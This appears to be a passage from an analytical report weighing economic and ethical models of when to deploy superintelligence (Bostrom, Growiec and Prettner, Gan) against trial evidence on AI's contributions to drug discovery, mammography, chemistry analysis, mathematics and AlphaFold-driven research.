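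Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He divides the future into the time before an AGI exists and a possible pause between its completion and its full deployment. Before completion, researchers can study only weaker systems and must guess which methods will carry over to the AGI. Once they have the AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

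On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years after completing the system. It can even be worth hurrying towards AGI to reach the period when safety research is most productive. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is but can test it. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing the tests and to hold it back if it keeps failing.

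The case for a late pause assumes that safety research would progress in a burst once researchers had an AGI to study. They would plausibly learn more from a real AGI, but none has ever been available, so the size of the burst is a guess. A developer who rushed to complete an AGI and then found no burst would have used up the time for nothing.

### What a year of waiting has to achieve

If superintelligence launched today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, how far would that risk have to fall in a year to justify waiting that long? The arithmetic below is this author's own and uses Bostrom's premises.

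At a death rate of 1 in 40, 2.5% of the people now alive die during the year. A fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to 2.5% × 0.8, or 2%, of the population. To offset these deaths, the risk must fall by about two percentage points, from 20% to 18%.

But the current death rate is lower than 1 in 40. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's some 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. The same calculation then gives 0.76% × 0.8, or 0.6%, so the risk has to fall only from 20% to 19.4%.

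The two rates differ because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live, whereas real death rates are low among the young and high among the old. This simplification distorts the results less for a wait of several decades, since today's population would age and its death rate would rise. For a one-year wait, it overstates deaths more than threefold. The overstatement matters most for the many short pauses the model recommends, and correcting it would make them longer.

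Reducing the risk of extinction from AI by 0.6 percentage points may be easy, but no test now in use could show a developer that a year's work had lowered it from 20% to 19.4%. Published estimates of the risk range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### A planner who would accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of everyone. Without transformative AI, by which they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is a one-off chance that the AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone immediately. In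 their main example the planner accepts this chance only if it is below 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper says 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.)

Much depends on how quickly people tire of getting richer. Economists describe this with a number called *relative risk aversion*, written θ. When θ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. When θ is 1 or less, it has none. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. With the same growth and a discount rate of 3%, changing θ has these effects:

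| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Another, less visible assumption matters almost as much. The model measures consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make sense only if a person could live on about a dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest satisfaction possible, so the planner will risk very little for the remaining 0.5%. If people consumed a more believable 50 times the minimum, the same equations would give a threshold of about 9%, which is 30 times the published figure but still far below Bostrom's 97%.

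The models' different treatment of future generations explains little of the rest of the gap. Growiec and Prettner count the whole future, but a 3% discount rate shrinks an endless future to the equivalent of about 33 years at today's level. In Bostrom's model, the average person loses 40 years in a catastrophe, so the losses in the two models are about the same size.

Growiec and Prettner assume that AI makes people richer but cures no one, while Bostrom assumes that it makes them live 35 times as long. Even a much smaller gain in lifespan would change the planner's answer. If AI doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80 and did nothing for their incomes, a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable under Bostrom's formula. Bostrom mentions a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it also lowers death rates. *The Economics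 of p(doom)* is therefore a good argument against risking humanity's survival for faster growth, but it doesn't answer a developer who promises to end disease, because its model doesn't include cures.

In Growiec and Prettner's account, growth of 30% a year requires people to hand over the important decisions to AI, because human managers would be too slow. The people deciding whether to take that gamble would probably be a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. A calculation based on the average person's caution would then be a poor guide to what they will do.

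### When a month of pause is worth most

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that a pause usually does more good before the end of development, which is where Bostrom would put it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. He takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

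Danger comes from two sources in Gan's model. Running a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one adds danger with every step. A pause in development stops the steps, but the existing system keeps running. The value of a month's pause is therefore

(share of later danger that a month of safety research removes × danger still ahead) − danger of running the present system for another month

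At the start of the modelled period, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current system is almost harmless. A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so a one-month pause lowers the overall risk from 75% to about 72%. As development continues, less danger remains to be removed and the system in use becomes more dangerous. From about month 16, a one-month pause does more harm than good. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, lowers the overall risk to 15%.

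Gan also looks for conditions that would favour a later pause, such as stronger models making safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or early findings becoming obsolete as the models change. The best time to pause is still the beginning if research becomes three times as productive by the end, and it moves only to month 2 if half of what researchers learn goes out of date. With both conditions it moves to about month 9, but the advantage is small. The late pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for the early one.

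Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause because they differ on whether a finished but unreleased system is safe to keep. In Bostrom's basic model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study a dangerous AI for a year at no risk from the AI itself. Gan assumes that the system can do harm as soon as it exists. If developers could reliably contain their systems, Bostrom's late pause would look much better. Gan's "early" pause would also not start today, because his model begins only when AI can replace software engineers.

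Gan says his magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. He leaves out deaths from disease and treats the harm of a pause as worse or later service to the developer's customers. Adding the deaths would not change his result. With a 75% risk of catastrophe and the actual death rate of 0.76% a year, a one-year wait would be justified if it lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Gan's early pause lowers it by 60 points. Someone who accepts his figures should want the pause even if they care only about people now alive.

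### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, whose lives extinction would prevent, even though he argued in 2003 that very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would survive at its present size for another 100,000 years, and that a successful launch would only add Bostrom's extra 1,360 years for each person now alive. Including later generations then lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 1.3%, by this report's arithmetic.

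Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the note that opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for future work, which "might never get done". He could also reply that humanity might not last 100,000 years without superintelligence, since engineered diseases or wars might end it first, and that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent them. This is a fair point, but it needs an estimate of those other dangers, which his model does not include.

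Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it would help someone engineer a devastating virus. He left out the risks of AI itself. Faster science was clearly worth having when he ignored the possible end of civilisation, but when he included it, the answer depended on the value of the distant future and on whose forecasts he used. Specialists' estimates of the extinction risk were about 140 times those of *superforecasters*, people with a good record of predicting near-term events. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figures and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up.

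The main objection of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not demand unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. He thinks most people would find it mad to be asked to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of a thousand years. He points out that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only when waiting makes the AI hardly any safer.

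The objection about consent is strong. A patient can agree to risky surgery, but here a few AI developers would be deciding for eight billion people. Bostrom's method also doesn't distinguish a gamble that everyone shares from a sacrifice of some people for others. He says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model would count it as acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

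Still, the people who would die while waiting have not agreed to wait. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. He argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch. If the world voted to wait, a healthy majority would be deciding the chances of a dying minority. Consent is still needed, but delay also needs some justification.

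Häggström also complains that Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause", which lets him recommend speed in memorable phrases and then, if someone objects, say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy. I think Häggström's complaint is partly right. Exploring a single ethical view is normal in philosophy, but the surgery comparison in the paper's opening lines isn't presented as depending on one, and it is the part people will remember.

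### Cures without superintelligence

How much people lose by waiting for superintelligence depends on what medicine can do in the meantime. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it.

Even a much smaller advance can have a large effect. In the earlier case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait was eight months. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the same formula would give a wait of more than six and a half years. The effect is weaker in Bostrom's more elaborate model. Even if deaths fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, most of the best pauses would lengthen only moderately, because he assumes a 3% discount rate and that safety research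 achieves most of its gains early.

Bostrom doubts that such an advance will come soon, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He tries eight scenarios for the progress of safety research but gives no probability for this one. He also assumes that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence is launched, as if its treatments needed no trials. Adding a ten-year lag between the launch and the cures would lower the 97% threshold only to about 96%. But leaving out the lag weakens his comparison of superintelligence with the alternatives, because he applies the delays of medicine only to the latter.

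The best objection to the mission argument's second step is that specialised models might deliver many of the cures while the more dangerous general systems are delayed. If a specialised model can find a cancer drug in 2030, a general model that could have found the same drug that year would save no additional lives with it. Delaying general AI forgoes only the benefit it would have added to what specialised models provide. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could come from specialised AI, or from uses of AGI that do not require its full deployment.

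If Amodei is right that the large gains need an AI that can do everything a biologist does, most of the benefit would come from that AI rather than from more limited ones. The timing models assume how much each kind of AI can do, but finding out requires experiments and trials.

Another reply is that safe and dangerous research cannot be separated. Specialised systems have dangers of their own, and Bostrom mentions new biological weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955, in a passage Clancy quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any attempt to separate them would probably fail within a decade. But Clancy remarks that if transformative AI could come soon, giving protective technology a lead of even a few years could be very valuable. A temporary pause in general AI could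 therefore still be useful.

A developer could let medical researchers use a powerful general model without offering it to the public. Debate over specialised and general models tends to overlook this middle course. Some of the danger would remain because the model would still exist, but it would be harder to claim that saving lives requires a general release.

### From a model to an actual release

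The timing models describe a single launch of superintelligence, on a date that one well-meaning planner can choose. In practice, a company decides whether to release the next version of a product while its competitors work on theirs. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual and that nobody controls the timing.

To apply his figures to a particular release, one would have to know how much sooner it would bring the cures. Holding back one model for a month would delay them by less than a month, and perhaps not at all if rivals carry on and scientists already have other tools. If the cures would prevent every death, a one-day delay in their arrival would mean 170,000 more deaths, and a one-month delay about five million. None of these papers estimates how long holding back a particular release would delay the cures, and nobody could sensibly do so for, say, OpenAI's decision to hold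 back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. The effect on risk is also uncertain, because a release may make a catastrophe more likely or may reveal a flaw while it is still harmless.

How a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which one could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, or chips might pile up during the pause and make progress dangerously fast afterwards. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than many of the waits in his own tables.

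The models also cannot show why a company released anything. Bostrom notes that some people may want AGI early for glory, profit or influence. An executive with those motives could cite the 170,000 daily deaths as easily as one who was sincerely troubled by them. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to press ahead, but he offers no evidence that it has influenced a decision at Anthropic. Gan reports that in September 2026 Amodei publicly argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities to gain a year or two for safety research.

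## Experiments and trials: what AI has been shown to do for science and medicine

To find out whether AI can produce the cures assumed in the models of waiting, researchers have to compare its work with an alternative, such as a human specialist, a placebo or the usual way of reading a scan, and measure the results in a laboratory or in patients. They had run a fair number of these tests by late 2026, and AI did well in many of them. However, most of the AI in the medical trials was specialised and had little in common with Claude or ChatGPT.

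Developers often cite weaker evidence. Anthropic, which calls faster scientific progress a core part of its public benefit mission, cited a benchmark on laboratory protocols when it introduced its tools for life scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on the benchmark, against a human baseline of 0.79. A benchmark tests a model on questions with known answers, so a model can score well without ever having designed a molecule that works.

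### Claude in the laboratory

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude could design *minibinders*, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. The company gave two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, a long prompt, internet access and time on powerful chips, but no further scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, generated candidates, improved them over several rounds and picked 30 designs per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets.

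Claude models designed at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the data were inconclusive. When the models worked on all their targets at once for 48 hours, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's succeeded. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it had separate 24-hour sessions for each target. Anthropic puts the typical success rate in protein design today at 10 to 15%. For one target, RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of entries in a competition that Adaptyv Bio ran. The model's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry. None of Claude's 90 designs worked for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface leaves little to hold on to.

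These are good results, and outsiders measured them. But Anthropic compared Claude with past projects, whose designers had different resources. Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of chip time in a 48-hour session. No team of experts worked with the same chips and deadline, so nobody knows how much of the higher success rate came from Claude and how much from computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that designing something that binds is only the first step towards a drug.

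The second experiment was much smaller. A chemist who has made a compound needs to confirm its identity and measure its purity. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows the compound's hydrogen atoms as a series of peaks, and liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) separates a sample into its components and measures their molecular masses. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a single sample from a contract laboratory. Claude returned the NMR analysis in 23 minutes and the LC-MS analysis in 19. Its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's, and it put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

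The close match in purity is partly a coincidence. According to the technical report on the test, *Automated processing of raw NMR and LC-MS data with Claude Opus 5* (Kamber, 2026), Claude worked from three peaks and the laboratory from seven. Over the part of the run that the laboratory used, Claude's data give a purity of 98.8%, because five of the laboratory's small peaks barely registered. That leaves 1.2% impurities instead of 3.7%, and the purpose of a purity test is to find impurities. The operator had spent less than two minutes processing the first NMR spectrum, so Claude was slower at that step, although it also interpreted the data and wrote a report.

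Claude's handling of the LC-MS file was more impressive. It couldn't find software that could read the manufacturer's undocumented format, so it worked out the format itself and confirmed the result by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. In the NMR work, it first reported that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked and corrected the number to two. One sample is not enough to tell how often it would miss a mistake like that.

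Google DeepMind and Yale University took Gemma, a small general-purpose language model, and trained it further on data about gene activity in single cells. According to Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025), they then used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. The model predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumours easier for the immune system to recognise, but only alongside a low level of interferon, an immune signal. In human cells of a kind absent from the training data, the combination raised antigen presentation, the display of protein fragments that immune cells look for, by about 50%. Silmitasertib alone had no effect. These results matched the model's prediction, but they came from cells in a dish, not from patients.

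### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, has the best claim of any drug to be AI's own work. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. The company used two specialised AI systems to discover it, as it explained when announcing the drug's phase 3 trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026). PandaOmics searched genetic and other biological data for a protein to target and ranked a little-studied one called TNIK highly. Chemistry42 generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical work, and that a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to continue.

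The phase 2a trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, was randomised (chance decided who received the drug) and double-blind (neither patients nor doctors knew who had received it). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that, for 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and 54 took rentosertib, in three groups of 18 with different doses. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

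The groups were so small that these averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, with an interval from −11 to 249 ml if the groups are treated as independent and the errors as roughly normal. That interval includes zero, so the result is promising but could still be luck. It also comes from the best of three doses. Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The evidence on quality of life was largely inconclusive.

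The phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Insilico plans to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the first patient took a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. No regulator has approved the drug. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told journalists that AI greatly speeds up the work before a drug candidate exists, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reported that Zhavoronkov also dated the discovery of the target to the end of 2019 and that the company hopes for approval by September 2030, almost 11 years later. Insilico says the early stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so by its own comparison AI has saved one to two and a half years.

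The best trial results are for zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly, itchy patches of skin. Takeda, the Japanese drugmaker that owns it, ran two randomised phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in 21 countries. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 31% on apremilast, an older pill, and 12% on placebo. Another phase 3 trial compared it with Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reported that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. The US Food and Drug Administration is reviewing the drug and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

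It is less clear how much AI contributed to this success. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that researchers already knew was important. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research, who said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound that the company identified in 2020. Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence of these drugs, but a weaker claim to the AI label than rentosertib, for which evidence is still limited.

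The same problem makes it hard to say whether any regulator has approved an AI-designed drug yet. In 2026 China conditionally approved Mprosevir for adults with mild or moderate COVID-19. Researchers at Westlake University and its partners began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA label, and a laboratory screen cut these to about 100. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026) reports that AI then reduced the list to nine within days, and that six of those proved highly active. The team chose one and spent another two years improving it. The AI was again specialised, as the researchers built a model for a single protein of the virus, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *3年半完成臨床試驗！陸首款AI輔助研發藥獲批上市 揭生醫產業新篇章*. It took three and a half years to get from discovery to the end of the trials, which is very fast, but other COVID-19 drugs also moved quickly, so AI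 was probably not the only reason.

Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports that the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a drug for a type of bile-duct cancer, in September 2026. The drug came from a platform that combines laboratory work with computational methods, including machine learning. According to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October. Both reports can be right, because there is no agreement on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as discovered or designed by AI.

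Some of these drugs have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to develop a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Rentosertib is being compared with a placebo, so even a perfect trial would show only whether the drug works, not whether AI chose a better drug than chemists would have. Finding that out would require giving similar projects to teams with and without AI and testing all their drugs in patients, which would take a decade or more.

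### Breast screening and diagnosis

By far the largest of these trials, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested AI that reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. Transpara, a specialised model that only reads breast images, gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, and the software also helped them spot suspicious areas, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

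Earlier analyses had shown that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. But they could still have missed many dangerous cancers. In the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years.

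| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | about 8.0 | about 6.8 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The ratio between the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. They also found that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, without raising more false alarms.

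The table's bottom row shows 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The other group therefore probably had a similar number of extra cancers that nobody had found two years later. Some of these cancers would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Finding such harmless cancers is called *overdiagnosis*, and it would also make AI look better at catching cancers, since each one counts as a success.

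*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the MASAI trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial is still the best evidence in this section that AI can improve medical care. It showed a large saving in radiologists' time, which holds whether or not AI increases overdiagnosis.

General models have a weaker record in the trials that Sánchez reviewed, most of which are now quite old. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis he included, doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% working alone, yet the doctors gained almost nothing from access to it. Today's models are much more capable, but that alone would not fix the problem, because GPT-4 was already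 good enough to help.

AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, a bowel examination, AI software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a possibly precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, doctors' detection rate in examinations without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using it routinely. That study compared results at the same service before and after the software was introduced, with no control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

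### Why a computer cannot check a cure

Frontier models have produced their most striking scientific results in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. As recently as August, Anthropic had reported only partial progress, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

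The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker starts with a precise statement of the theorem and a short list of accepted axioms and rules, then accepts each line of the proof only if the rules allow it. If it accepts the last line, the theorem is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange the reasoning is. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any person could read carefully, but the Lean community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but it is short enough for them to do so.

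Researchers have to test a molecule in people to learn whether it will heal a scarred lung, because no one has a complete list of the rules that govern the human body from which to deduce the answer. They compare patients who got the molecule with others who did not. Bodies vary, and some patients improve without treatment, so the result is an average with a margin of error. It applies only to patients like those in the trial and only for as long as the trial lasted, so a drug that helps for a year could still cause harm in the fifth.

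Mistakes are also much more serious in medicine. Claude could submit a thousand false proofs for the checker to reject and waste only some electricity. With drugs, each attempt takes months or years and can injure someone. This also makes it harder for AI to improve by practice, since a model that learns from trial and error needs a great many results. Anthropic itself observes that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where people can verify the answer fairly quickly.

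Patients want to live longer and feel better, but this takes years to observe, so researchers often measure something that appears sooner. The rentosertib trial measured lung capacity, MASAI counted interval cancers, and the FDA approved lirafugratinib because tumours responded in 46% of 116 patients. These are all sensible things to measure, but a treatment can improve them without helping patients live longer or feel better.

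The proof is strong evidence for part of what Amodei claims. AI can supply the kind of intelligence that a very hard problem needs, and progress can be very fast where intelligence is the only scarce ingredient. But the proof is weak evidence of how fast the rest of medicine can move. AI may eventually simulate the body well enough to replace trials, but researchers would need trials to check the simulation against real patients before anyone should trust it with a new kind of drug.

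Amodei's better reply is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Zasocitinib is a useful test of this because it works so well. A trial with 20 patients in each group would almost certainly have detected the gap between 71% and 11% that Takeda found in one of its studies. Takeda still collected data on nearly 3,000 patients, partly because it had to look for side effects. However well a drug works, if it seriously harms one person in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

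Regulators accept more risk for deadly diseases, though. The FDA approved lirafugratinib based on those 116 patients, with no comparison group. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for cancers that kill quickly and weakest for long-term conditions and preventive drugs for healthy people. Much of what he predicts, including a doubled lifespan, would probably depend on drugs for long-term conditions and prevention.

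### Specialised and frontier models compared

The drug trials and MASAI involved specialised models or simulations. Frontier models produced the mathematical proof, ran the protein-design project and analysed the chemistry files. At first sight, this counts against the idea that curing disease requires frontier models, since everything that has reached a patient came from narrower tools.

The dates weaken that conclusion considerably. Drugs in phase 3 in 2026 generally began development around 2020. Insilico chose its target in 2019, Nimbus identified its compound in 2020, and MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, all before ChatGPT existed. Frontier models could not have contributed to any of this, and if they are now designing excellent drugs, trials will not show it until the 2030s. The record shows that specialised AI is enough to produce some real medical benefits, but it cannot yet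 show whether frontier models would do better.

The protein-design experiment gives a more direct measure of how much a more capable general model adds, and the difference was surprisingly small. Claude operated freely downloadable specialised models for designing and folding proteins, work that usually takes experts days or weeks. The two kinds of AI worked as one system, so it makes little sense to credit the results to either alone. Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, produced 104 binders from 390 designs (26.7%) and Opus 4.8 produced 88 from 390 (22.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several expert groups have struggled with, while Mythos Preview failed. Giving Mythos Preview a separate session for each target, with more computing time in total, made more difference than switching models, although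 the two sets of targets were not quite the same.

In this one task, a general model was useful, but the most capable model had no clear advantage over the next most capable. Amodei's case is about an AI with far broader ability, one that could choose the disease, find the target, design the drug and plan the trial, and nobody has tested that from start to finish.

Anthropic ran the experiment in-house, so it did not depend on a public release either. When Anthropic published the results in August 2026, it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. The company said a programme to give scientists access was one of its highest priorities.

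## Drug pipelines and research records: how fast results reach patients

Records of many drug projects can show how many fail and how long patients usually wait for the ones that succeed, which a good result for one drug cannot. AlphaFold 2, the version of Google DeepMind's protein model that appeared in 2021, has one of the longest records. That record is also a fair test of Amodei's theory of progress, since he expects tools like AlphaFold to drive advances in biology and cures to follow.

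### AlphaFold after five years

Scientists took up AlphaFold 2 very quickly. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, traced citations from its three core papers and found 550,000 publications linked to them directly or indirectly. They estimate that 218,000 articles used some part of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Any popular tool would look important by these counts, so they also examined whether research that built on AlphaFold did better than ordinary work in structural biology (the study of protein shapes) and work that built on other recent advances in the field, which scientists cite heavily and for similar purposes.

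| Outcome | Compared with ordinary structural biology | Compared with other leading advances |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental protein structures submitted by researchers | 45–49% higher | Higher |
| Researchers' publications | 2.5% higher | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | Twice as high | Twice the increase for other AI protein predictors |
| Chance that a patent cites the research | 22.6–34.2% higher | Similar |

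AlphaFold had a clear lead in protein structures, the task closest to its own. In patents it did about as well as other good methods. Its clinical citation figure looks better but applies only to papers, and the researchers who adopted AlphaFold saw no increase in clinical citations of their work. A clinical citation also doesn't mean that a treatment has been developed.

The Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind, but kept control of the method and the report. In its account of the results, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that patents were significantly more likely to cite AlphaFold-linked research than typical work in structural biology. This is true but omits the more demanding comparison. The Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on applied outcomes "moderate and mixed".

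Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on two groups of proteins before and after AlphaFold's release, using a database of 570,000 important proteins. The control group was the 8% whose structures laboratories had already determined by experiment. A predicted structure added little for those proteins, but it was new information for the rest. Basic research on the newly mapped proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the control group. Some of that increase may come from scientists switching from one protein to another, since the method measures only the difference between the groups.

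They then looked for an effect on medicine by counting published tests of whether a potential drug attaches to a given protein, an early step in finding a drug. In the three years after the release, these tests did not shift towards the newly mapped proteins. The data are noisy and companies keep many of their tests private, so they could have missed a modest rise.

The two studies seem to disagree about laboratory work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold's users submitted many more experimental structures, while Hill and Stein found that the total number hardly changed. Both can be right if the most productive laboratories were the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, as earlier research had found they were. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar careers to reduce this bias, but matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. The flat total suggests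 that part of the 45–49% difference reflects existing differences between users and non-users.

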